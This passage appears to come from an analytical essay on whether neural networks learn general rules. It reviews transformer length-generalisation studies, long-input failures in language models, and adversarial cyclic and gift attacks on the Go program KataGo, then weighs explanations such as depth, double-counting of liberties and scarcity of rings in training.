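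That evidence is strong for small networks. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Of 17 finite-automaton patterns, transformers with position information generalised on the 13 that have programs in the extended form of C-RASP and failed on the 4 that don't. Transformers also generalised on majority and copying without repeats, but not on copying with repeats. All these tasks are in TC0, so the usual classes of circuit depth don't predict which will generalise. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying transformers of the kind that chatbots use.

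Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out exactly which finite-automaton patterns have a program in basic C-RASP. They tested 125 patterns, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500, and the theory's predictions held. Two of the patterns look almost the same. In one, strings are built from the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and in the other, from the blocks ab and aabb.

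If a is a step up and b is a step down, the block bbaa passes through height −1 twice, first going down and then coming back up. The number of steps down from −1 minus the number of steps up from it therefore shows which half of the block we are in. The block aabb passes through height 1 twice, but a step down may follow either time, because ab is also a block. The corresponding count at height 1 therefore does not separate the halves, and neither does any other C-RASP count. The trained networks' accuracy on longer strings differed sharply between the two patterns.

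Li and Cotterell's results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. A C-RASP program can recognise brackets nested to a fixed depth, but Li and Cotterell's best transformer was only 87.7 per cent accurate when brackets could not be nested at all, and 83.4 per cent when they could be nested once. This is probably because their networks had less help. They received one yes-or-no label for each string, while those of Yang and colleagues received the correct state of the automaton after every symbol. Yang and colleagues also chose the settings that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starts for each pattern, and reported the best successful one. So the existence of a C-RASP program seems to mean that training can find a general solution under favourable conditions, but not that it usually will.

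### How many layers a general rule needs

Depth matters within C-RASP too. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) studies transformers that round every number to a fixed precision except while computing an average, and proves that those with k layers can compute exactly what C-RASP can when counts are nested at most k deep. For example, counting the b's that have at least one a before them uses two nested counts.

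The test task was to decide whether a string consists of a given number of alternating blocks, such as aaabbaab, which has four. Each extra block requires one more level of nesting. The theory predicts that k layers can recognise k + 2 blocks at every length but not k + 3. The table gives the accuracy of trained transformers with the predicted number of layers and with one fewer.

| Blocks | Layers needed | Accuracy with that many | Accuracy with one fewer |
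|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| 8 | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| 10 | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| 12 | 10 | 62% | 27% |

The prediction fits well up to ten blocks. At twelve, the network has enough layers but training no longer finds a good solution.

By this count, a rule that works at every length can need far more depth than one that works up to a known length. An 80-layer network of this kind can recognise at most 82 blocks. With Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling method, 80 layers are enough for any string of up to 262,144 tokens, however many blocks it has. However, that method assumes a known maximum length and precision that grows with that length. A network could therefore be deep enough for every input it will receive but too shallow for the kind of general rule that training tends to find.

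### Large language models

All these networks were small and trained on a single task. A large language model has seen far more varied text, including many long documents, and might have learned general methods that a small network does not. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 tokens almost perfectly, even with repeated tokens. They then had to copy about 500 tokens of lorem ipsum, a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. When a copy went wrong, the error almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places, as "the" is in "the cat saw the dog".

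Veitsman and colleagues also gave a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 extra training on ten copying and look-up tasks, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. On inputs of 101 to 200 tokens, it stayed perfect on the six tasks that have a program in the extended form of C-RASP and got worse on the other four. For example, it could still find what followed the first occurrence of a token but became unreliable at finding what followed the last. Broad training had not removed the limit in this model, though it is only one model and an old one.

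Newer models still make mistakes on long, simple inputs. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that every model tested copied less accurately as the text grew longer, and that the models did especially badly on text with many repeated passages. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted items correctly up to about 317, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. Another leading model could count to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. Counting is in TC0 and needs no extra depth for longer lists, so lack of depth probably doesn't explain these failures.

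*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares tasks on both sides of the presumed depth limit. It tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on following the state of finite automata. The tasks fell into four groups:

- patterns that an automaton can check without returning to a state it has left;
- patterns that involve no counting in cycles;
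- patterns such as parity, which count in cycles but which a fixed-depth transformer can express;
- patterns from the full range of automata, some of which are as hard as shuffles of five objects.

All four models did well on the first two groups. On the other two, they did no better than guessing once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. If the line between TC0 and NC1 had determined the results, the models should have passed the third group and failed only the fourth. Their success on the second group doesn't quite fit C-RASP either, because that group includes patterns for which C-RASP has no program. These models can reason in writing before they answer, so the test doesn't isolate a single forward pass.

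None of these tasks involves harm or deception, and what a model learns about parity may be a poor guide to what it learns about injuries. Developers can also train on longer inputs, and Veitsman and colleagues leave open whether length generalization still matters for models that have seen very long texts. But a long text may not contain a long chain of causes. Saparov and colleagues' random graphs rarely required looking more than two steps ahead, even when they had dozens of points. If descriptions of harm are similar, a model could train on million-token documents and still see few causal chains long enough to teach it the general rule.

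## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The networks in those training experiments were small, and the researchers chose the test inputs. Go programs are a harder test of premise 4 because they play far better than any human and because an opponent can search for positions in which they fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. The opponent beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in nearly all games, but it loses to human amateurs.

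### The rules that matter

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a board with 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player with more stones and enclosed territory combined wins.

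A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but cannot fill the first, because a stone placed there has no liberties and the group still has the other eye.

A group without two eyes can sometimes save itself by capturing the stones surrounding it. Suppose 14 black stones form a ring around two rows of three points. White has stones on five of these six points and on every point next to the outside of the ring. The empty point, in the middle of the upper row, is the last liberty of both the ring and the five white stones inside. If White moves next, it can play there and capture all 14 black stones, but if Black plays there first, it captures the five white stones and has room for two eyes.

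To count a group's liberties, a player has to know which stones belong to it, which is again the problem of connection. People do this easily on a Go board by tracing the group with their eyes and counting the empty points next to it.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo combines a neural network with search. Given a position, the network predicts the best next moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, as KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. The version of the network that Wang and colleagues attacked dates from 2022 and is a fixed-depth convolutional network with 40 blocks of layers.

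The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each visit has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search picks one move after another until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position.
3. The search updates the average evaluation of every position along the path.

On KataGo's own turns, the search picks the move c with the highest value of

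V(c) + α · P(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after c, P(c) is the plausibility the network assigns to the move, S is the number of positions examined from this point on, S(c) is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average evaluations so far. The second favours plausible moves that the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most.

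KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training brought the network's suggested moves closer to those the search had favoured, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than about 128 visits per move it is stronger than any human.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

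Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's weights and trained a separate program, the adversary, to beat it, whereas in ordinary self-play both sides improve together. The attack could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary's network had 6 blocks and started from random weights.

The attack used KataGo's training method with three changes. First, the adversary learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Second, when it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which let it find moves that are poor in general but that KataGo answers badly. Third, it started against an early, weak version of KataGo, because a random network would lose every game to a superhuman opponent. It moved on to a stronger version each time its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50 per cent and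 later 75. The main run had 28 stages, the last against the strongest network with 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. Under the scoring rules, an area with enemy stones still in it counts for neither player, so KataGo had to capture the scattered stones before the game ended. In 247 of 250 games it passed instead. On average it predicted a win by about 135 points and lost by 86. This adversary, trained with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's compute, won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, but had no success once KataGo used 32 search visits.

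Human players would agree to treat the scattered stones as captured and remove them, so some people objected that KataGo had only followed human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that it had trained under these rules. The trick is narrow, though, and a simple rule stops it. When they forbade KataGo from passing while it had any useful move left, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

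They repeated the training against this defended version. About two-fifths of the way through, the new adversary was beating KataGo without search by luring it into building one huge group with few liberties. The group was only sometimes a ring, and the method almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. From about the halfway point, the adversary relied mostly on rings. It learned to set traps several moves deep only near the end of training, and its results against KataGo with search then rose sharply.

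### What the cyclic attack looks like

In a typical game, KataGo plays Black and searches 1,600 positions per move. The adversary, playing White, opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90 per cent. Around move 20, White leaves a group of four stones in one quarter of the board, where by normal standards it is dead. Black's stones spread around it. From move 74, White begins to surround those black stones, and over more than a hundred moves they close into a ring with white stones both inside and outside.

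Black can escape until White's move 189, and Wang and colleagues think a player with only a few months' experience might find the escape, but KataGo plays elsewhere. In games like this, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the ring is captured, often until one move before.

Black's usual defence, as in the 14-stone example, is to capture the white stones inside the ring before White captures the ring. Those white stones have few liberties and cannot gain more.

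### How often it works

The adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo without search. With 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than the best humans, KataGo still lost 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games. It lost 97.3 per cent without the rule against passing, so the rule had not created the weakness.

More search reduced KataGo's losses, but slowly. It lost 82 per cent of games at a million visits per move and 72 per cent at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Each figure comes from 50 games, so the true loss rate at ten million visits could be from about 58 to 84 per cent.

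Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on single positions. A Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and picked the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. The fully trained adversary's traps are harder for KataGo to detect. The expert picked five such positions from games this adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits, and KataGo chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

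Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo, or 10 per cent under a later, higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

The adversary beats KataGo despite being a weaker Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. They also put it on KGS, a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ended up ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

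### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without computer help. The 14 wins out of 15 mentioned earlier came against the top-ranked program on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. Pelrine then gave it a head start of three, five and finally nine extra stones, and won each time. With a nine-stone head start, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

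The adversary itself transfers less well. With no further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against Facebook's ELF OpenGo. That is still far more than strong humans manage, and the adversary was at a disadvantage because it was predicting KataGo's replies while playing a different program. Human players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo and at least two more programs, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. A person can adapt the attack to a new opponent, so the human results are better evidence that the weakness is common to these programs.

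### Training on the attack

Wu quickly began training KataGo against cyclic attacks. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, has started from positions where such an attack is under way. Wu also spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the newest network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

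Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this protection by resuming the adversary's training against the defended program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent. The new attack was a slight variation on the old one, and the extra training took 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from two of the newer adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, one adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 per cent to zero, and the other's from 65 per cent to 3. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Because they started from an existing adversary, the training took only 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor, less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train that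 network.

One of the two adversaries that Wu's additions stopped exploited a serious weakness in KataGo that has nothing to do with rings. It relied on the rule that no move may recreate an earlier board position. KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, as if it could take one back, but the recapture would have repeated an earlier position and was therefore illegal. A group that KataGo had treated as dead then survived. Tseng and colleagues call this the gift attack. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, although one of the inputs to KataGo's network marks exactly which moves this rule forbids.

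### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's training used positions from attacks that others had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both finding attacks and training against them. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its games and against itself in the rest. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against if it searched at least a little, but its win rate rarely reached 100 per cent.

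They then trained the adversary again without retraining KataGo in response, and it won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh adversary that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81 per cent at 512 visits, with under 5 per cent of the defended program's compute. This fresh adversary gets KataGo to build a long ring in which pairs of stones face each other across a gap. The shape is normally strong, because if White plays in the gap, Black can connect on the other side. The adversary then threatens to cut one of these links. KataGo protects the link by filling the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move.

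All the adversaries from the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the shape of the white group inside. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who can defend against one of them can defend against all of them. KataGo had to learn each variation separately, and the training made it weaker at ordinary Go. The original 2022 network beat the nine-round version in 66 per cent of games.

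The defender does have some hope, because over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make the programs resistant, if someone finds a way to produce the attacks with less compute.

### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

Every program with a published design that had lost to cyclic attacks used a convolutional network. One suspicion was that the small windows in such a network's layers make it more likely to judge groups by local features. A transformer's attention has no such windows, so Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a 16-layer vision transformer, a type designed for images. The program learned by self-play, as KataGo had. With 32,768 visits per move, it played at roughly the level of the best humans.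 It won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had weaknesses that KataGo no longer had. In one game published by Wang and colleagues, against the professional Ryan Li, the transformer mishandled a complicated opening called the flying dagger. Older programs had the same problem, and KataGo had overcome it by training on hand-made positions.

The cyclic attack also worked against the transformer. The original adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Its training took more than four times as much compute in total as the transformer's, but nearly all of that went into the original attack on KataGo, and the further training took less compute than training the transformer. The test makes it unlikely that convolution is the cause of the vulnerability.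 It is weaker evidence about depth, because Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

### How much search helps the defended programs

The table gives the share of games that each adversary won at three levels of search, where Tseng and colleagues report one.

| Program under attack | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
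| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, last of the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, with linked pairs | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, passes at the start | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, further trained | – | – | 78% |

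More search nearly eliminates some attacks but only weakens others. The two adversaries that nearly always fail at 4,096 visits had trained against at most 512, but so had three of those that still work at 65,536, so the amount of search they trained against doesn't fully explain the difference. To judge whether search helps as much as it should, Tseng and colleagues compared each adversary with a copy of the program that used a fixed amount of search. The program needs more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome its copy.

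These results matter more for premise 4 than the number of patches anyone can list. The attacked positions fit on an ordinary board, arise through legal moves, and can be handled by an amateur. An adversary without access to the program's weights found them using a fraction of the compute needed to build the program.

### Go programs in late 2026

KataGo has since begun moving to transformer networks. According to the KataGo training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support them, and they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. On 25 August the first transformers joined the main training run, and KataGo began switching its self-play to them. The analysis service AI Sensei has moved its servers to the strongest of the new networks, and its *Transformers are here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

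Fewer misreadings in ordinary games do not show that the new networks can resist an attacker. Nobody appears to have published a cyclic attack on them, or a test in which they withstood one, so the results on the May 2024 network are still the best guide. The new networks may be vulnerable, since the 2024 vision transformer lost most of its games, and Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of transformer and convolutional designs that resisted cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but remained vulnerable. But KataGo's transformers could do better because they belong to a training run that has included attack positions since 2022, whereas the 2024 transformer was not trained on such positions.

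Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in an official series in 2026, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Shin Jin-seo rallies to beat KataGo*. He won 2–1, according to Live in the Future, which describes this as the first official series that a professional has won against a leading Go program. Shin started each game with two extra stones and had more time because humans can no longer compete with the best programs on equal terms, as Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains. The series measured ordinary playing strength, not vulnerability to the cyclic attack, and shows that the gap between KataGo and the best human is now about two stones and some thinking time. Pelrine, an amateur using the cyclic attack, had given a version of KataGo nine stones and still won.

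## Competing explanations of the Go failure

Counting a ring's liberties is a form of the connection problem, so the cyclic attack looks like the failure the depth argument predicts. But Go programmers and researchers have proposed several other explanations. They make different predictions about which positions a network will misjudge and what would fix the problem.

### Counting the layers

Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives 36 layers for the 361 points of a full board. Their construction needs about 47 million blank tokens at that size, so the figure doesn't apply to a convolutional network like KataGo's, where the important factor is how far information can travel.

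The KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks. David Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes the design. Before the first block, a five-by-five convolution moves information two points in every direction. Each block then applies two three-by-three convolutions, each of which moves information one more point. By the end of the 40th block, information about a stone can travel 82 points. A few blocks also compute averages and maximums over the whole board, which carry some information any distance in one step.

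Rings are much shorter than that. The largest square ring that leaves White room to surround it runs one line in from the edge. It has 64 stones, and no two are more than 32 links apart. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary also builds rings and wins on smaller boards, down to 12 by 12. The same kind of ring has 36 stones there, so information could go round it twice before the last layer.

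The cyclic attacks don't use groups that are too long for the network, although such groups are possible. If Black filled every other row of the board and joined the rows at alternate ends, the stones would form a winding chain with 198 links from end to end, too many for the network to cover in 82 steps.

Too little depth is a more likely explanation for the vision transformer's failure, because it has only 16 layers. Tseng and colleagues considered this explanation and argued that a network too shallow to take in a whole ring should do better on small boards. But their adversary still beat it on a 13-by-13 board, and they constructed an 11-by-11 position in which it misjudged a ring even with 512 visits.

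The formula gives 32 layers for an 11-by-11 board, so it doesn't guarantee that 16 are enough. But the formula has to cover every possible group, and a square ring can need fewer layers. The largest one with room around it has 32 stones, with at most 16 links between any two. Four doublings cover that distance in eight layers. This comparison is rough because the vision transformer has no blank tokens. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help, though a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

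### Counting the same liberty twice

In an online discussion of the attack, Wu proposed a specific mechanism. A convolution passes information only between nearby points, so a simple way to count liberties is to pass partial counts from stone to stone. The count a stone passes to a neighbour is the number of its own adjacent liberties plus the partial counts it has received from its other neighbours.

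Suppose three stones are in a row, and the left stone has one liberty next to it, the middle stone none and the right stone two. The middle stone receives 1 from the left and 2 from the right, and passes each number on to the stone on the other side. Adding each stone's own liberties to the numbers it has received gives the correct total of 3 for every stone. The method works for any group shaped like a tree, which can branch but has no loops.

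On a ring, the numbers keep circulating. The 14 black stones around two rows of three points have a single liberty, in the middle of the upper row. Only one black stone touches that liberty, and it passes a 1 in both directions. Seven steps later, both numbers reach the stone on the opposite side, where the count becomes 2. After 14 steps they are back at the first stone, where the method adds the same liberty again and passes on a 2 each way. If all 80 of the three-by-three convolutions worked like this, the count would end at 11 for the first stone and 12 for the one opposite. The group would then seem to be in no danger, although it could be captured in one move.

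If this explanation is correct, KataGo should misjudge the ring but correctly judge the same ring with one corner stone replaced by a white one, although the two positions are nearly the same to a human player. The white stones inside are still shut in after the change, because the corner touches them only diagonally. But the black stones now form a bent line of 13, and the numbers stop at its two ends, so the count is correct.

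Wu reported this pattern. Across many positions, the misjudgement went away when Wu edited the board to break the ring, even when the group inside stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues then made very small edits, such as swapping the colour of one stone or of two adjacent ones. They chose edits that changed the score by at most a point and didn't change any group's status, any liberty count or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and edited boards very differently.

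A shortage of depth does not easily explain this result. No two stones in the ring of 14 are more than 7 links apart, but the ends of the broken ring are 12 links apart. A network with too little depth should therefore do worse on the broken ring, but KataGo does better on it.

Depth could still matter if a correct method for rings needed more layers than the simple one. One correct method gives each liberty a label, such as its number on the board, and passes along a short list of the highest labels received so far. A label that arrives twice is counted only once, so a list of ten labels counts correctly up to ten on any group. The labels need to travel only halfway round a ring, but merging the lists takes extra convolutions at every step. A network with 80 convolutions has eleven for each of the seven steps on the small ring, but only two or three per step on the ring of 64. Depth might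 therefore become a limit on the largest rings, though not on those that fooled KataGo on a 12-by-12 board.

### Objections, and the case for eyes

An objection in the post that started the discussion was that Wu's theory couldn't fully explain the failure, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this was evidence for the theory, since KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, so the ring must be what matters. In Wu's tests, it made no difference whether most of the liberties lay inside the ring or outside.

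Another participant suspected that the failure was a quirk of KataGo, because the adversary rarely beat other programs. But Wu had tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged the rings. Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that the proposed mechanism was broadly right, or at least that the main cause was convolution combined with a shortage of examples.

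KataGo's inputs are a problem for the theory in its simplest form. Ordinary code marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, and the network receives these marks along with the board. Wu remarked that networks without such inputs have trouble with large, sprawling groups, and that supplying liberty counts seemed to remove their blind spots for groups short of liberties. Yet the cyclic attack works against KataGo even with these inputs. When a ring has three liberties left, the code marks its stones accordingly, but KataGo often still predicts a win with high confidence until one move before the capture.

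One possible explanation is that KataGo loses its last chance to save the ring before its inputs mark the ring as short of liberties. The inputs don't distinguish between four liberties and forty, so the network has to estimate larger counts itself. But this doesn't explain why KataGo stays confident after the marks appear.

Wu has since suggested studying eyes instead, because the same misjudgement seems to affect them. A network that passes partial counts of eyes around a ring can count one eye twice. Since two eyes make a group safe, a network that has counted two would give little weight to a mark showing that the group has one liberty. Eyes would also be easier to study, since the count only has to reach two.

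Neither version fits every case neatly. In some games the adversary lost, its ring was missing one stone, and Wang and colleagues think KataGo probably still treats such a shape as a ring. Information passed strictly from stone to stone would stop at the gap. Perhaps the network treats stones that are sure to connect as already connected, as Go players do.

### Looking inside the networks

KataGo's 40-block network stores 256 numbers for each point of the board. A channel is the map of one of these numbers across the board. Wang and colleagues compared the channels for pairs of boards that differed only in whether the ring was closed. The differences were small up to layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board.

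The same channels stood out in a second comparison, in which the original network and a later version trained on ring positions evaluated the same board. Two further checks linked the channels to rings. The difference was fainter when the ring was safe for other reasons, and moving a stone produced no such difference when the ring was already broken.

The network does register whether a ring is closed, which is evidence against the idea that rings are too big for it to detect. The signal appears late, at layer 26 in Wang and colleagues' numbering, which is the 25th block. By then, information can have travelled 52 points. We would expect a late signal if an error builds up as numbers go round the ring, but other mechanisms could also produce one. Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may show the effects of the error rather than its source.

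Haoxing Du, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, studied how Leela Zero processes ladders. A ladder is a chase that zigzags diagonally across the board. The attacker keeps reducing a group to one liberty, and the defender keeps extending it by one stone. If the chase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group, but a stone of the defender's colour in the path of the chase can save the group. Du found that a very small part of the network detects such a stone, and one channel matters far more than the rest. That channel responds about as early as the convolutions can carry information from the distant stone. The network had learned a compact method for this common pattern that wastes few layers.

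Du chose Leela Zero partly because KataGo receives ladder information as an input, which would have made the question uninteresting. The study did not cover the cyclic attack. In the discussion with Wu, Du mentioned that a group at Redwood had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had not got far. Support for Wu's mechanism therefore comes from which boards the networks misjudge, rather than from finding partial counts inside them.

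### Adding attention

If convolution handles local patterns well but whole-board patterns badly, adding attention should help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) tested this by comparing two ten-block networks, one with only convolutional blocks and one with three transformer blocks among the ten. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players.

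The test on rings used 24 games in which Wang and colleagues' adversary had trapped KataGo. The networks had to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. A network that always answered 0 would have an error of 1, so the mixed network did no better on average than this baseline, and the convolutional network often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence.

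Both networks then played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 openings that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. To test ladders, Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the chased group would escape. Its accuracy was 59 per cent with the convolutional network and 80 per cent with the mixed one.

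Attention clearly helped, but this may have been because the networks were small. Ten convolutional blocks carry information only about 20 points, so some long rings and ladders may have been out of reach. KataGo's 40 blocks carry it four times as far, yet KataGo still failed. The 24 per cent success rate may also understate how often an adapted attack would succeed, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. Further training made it far more successful against Tseng and colleagues' transformer.

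Tseng and colleagues trained a ten-block convolutional network by self-play alongside their transformer. Both became vulnerable to the original adversary early in training, and further training made them stronger at Go but also more vulnerable. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more resistant. But the adversary adapted to the transformer also did well against the convolutional network, which suggests that the two networks had learned a similar error. Wu had declined to predict whether a transformer would do better. The transformer's failure weakens the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, but not the part that depends on a shortage of examples.

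### Too few rings

Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A counting method that fails only on such rings is right in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so replacing it would hardly improve the network's score. By contrast, the tiny rings around single eyes appear constantly, and a few layers can recognise them as shapes.

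If the network failed because its training games contained too few rings, adding more should change its judgement without any change to its design. Two months after KataGo's training began to include rings, Wu reported that its evaluations of many ring positions had shifted dramatically and were still improving. The retrained network that Wang and colleagues examined judges some ring positions better than the one they attacked. Both have 40 blocks, so the original network was deep enough for at least those positions.

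Self-play could make the scarcity worse. The same network plays both sides, so if it wrongly treats a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the error. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, now that convolution seems not to be the cause. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network misjudged rings after learning from human games, which also contain few large rings, so self-play isn't necessary for the failure.

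The gift attack causes a similar failure without any long group of stones, and avoiding it takes only two or three moves of foresight. Wu found that KataGo's raw outputs for these positions stayed the same under different versions of the rule against repeating positions. The rule almost never affects the best move, and the shape involved is usually harmless, so Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as always harmless. On this account, the error comes from a shortcut that is nearly always right, as in Wu's explanation of the ring failure, but it does not depend on the network's depth.

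The scarcity of large rings in training doesn't by itself explain why KataGo's knowledge of ordinary groups fails to carry over to them. A person who has never seen a large ring can still count its liberties, because the counting rule is the same for groups of any shape. The explanation also requires a shortcut like the one Wu describes, which gives the right answer on trees and the wrong one on rings.

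### Why search does not repair the error

Bram Cohen, in *The weakness of AI Go programs*, blames the failure on the separation between these programs' search and their neural network's judgement. A human player can work out a local fight and then revise their judgement of the whole board. In Cohen's view, current Go programs have no mechanism for this.

The search also repeats much of its work. Suppose White needs eight moves to fill a ring's liberties and can play them in any order. A person can just count to eight, but a search that treats every order as a separate line of play has 40,320 lines to consider, before including Black's replies. Wu has described the same weakness with ladders, which KataGo's search may solve in one variation and then have to solve again in hundreds of others.

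On this account, search should cope with traps that close soon but fail on slower ones. Wang and colleagues compared 25 games won by an early version of their adversary with 25 won by the final version against KataGo at ten million visits. KataGo's last chance to save itself came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the early version's games and 8.4 moves before it in the final version's. The adversary had apparently learned to set slower traps as KataGo searched more.

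Cohen slightly overstates the separation between the network and the search, because KataGo's training adjusts the network to match what the search found. But that can teach the network about rings only if rings come up in the training games. More importantly, Cohen's explanation doesn't account for the original error. KataGo's network misjudges rings even without search, while the same combination of network and search works extremely well in ordinary fights.

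### Representation or learning

One participant in Wu's discussion described what would happen if the network couldn't represent rings in general. An attacker would build rings in the top left of the board until the network learned to avoid them there. The attacker would then switch to the top right, and the network would learn to avoid rings there but lose what it had learned about the top left. This cycle would continue indefinitely as the attacker moved from corner to corner.

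In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, however, KataGo kept its defences against earlier adversaries as it learned new ones. The test isn't clean, because KataGo's training data still included games against every earlier adversary. Still, one network of unchanged depth could defend well against nine versions of the attack at once.

The defensively trained network did not learn a rule that covered new rings, perhaps because it lacks the capacity for such a rule or because it had too little practice. The defensive training took 282 days on a single graphics processor, less than 2 per cent of what the original network had needed, and each adversary mostly repeated its own kind of ring. Wu points out that ring fights differ in many respects, including the size of the ring, its eyes, the liberties of every group and whether the group inside is alive. Practice with nine adversaries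 covers few of the combinations.

The adversary's network offers some evidence that anticipating the capture of a ring doesn't require great depth. It has 6 blocks, so its convolutions carry information only 14 points across the board. Its estimates of who would win moved gradually through the games, while KataGo's strongly favored the wrong player until they changed abruptly. But the adversary had learned to predict games against KataGo, in which rings often fall because KataGo fails to defend them, so it may not judge rings correctly in general.

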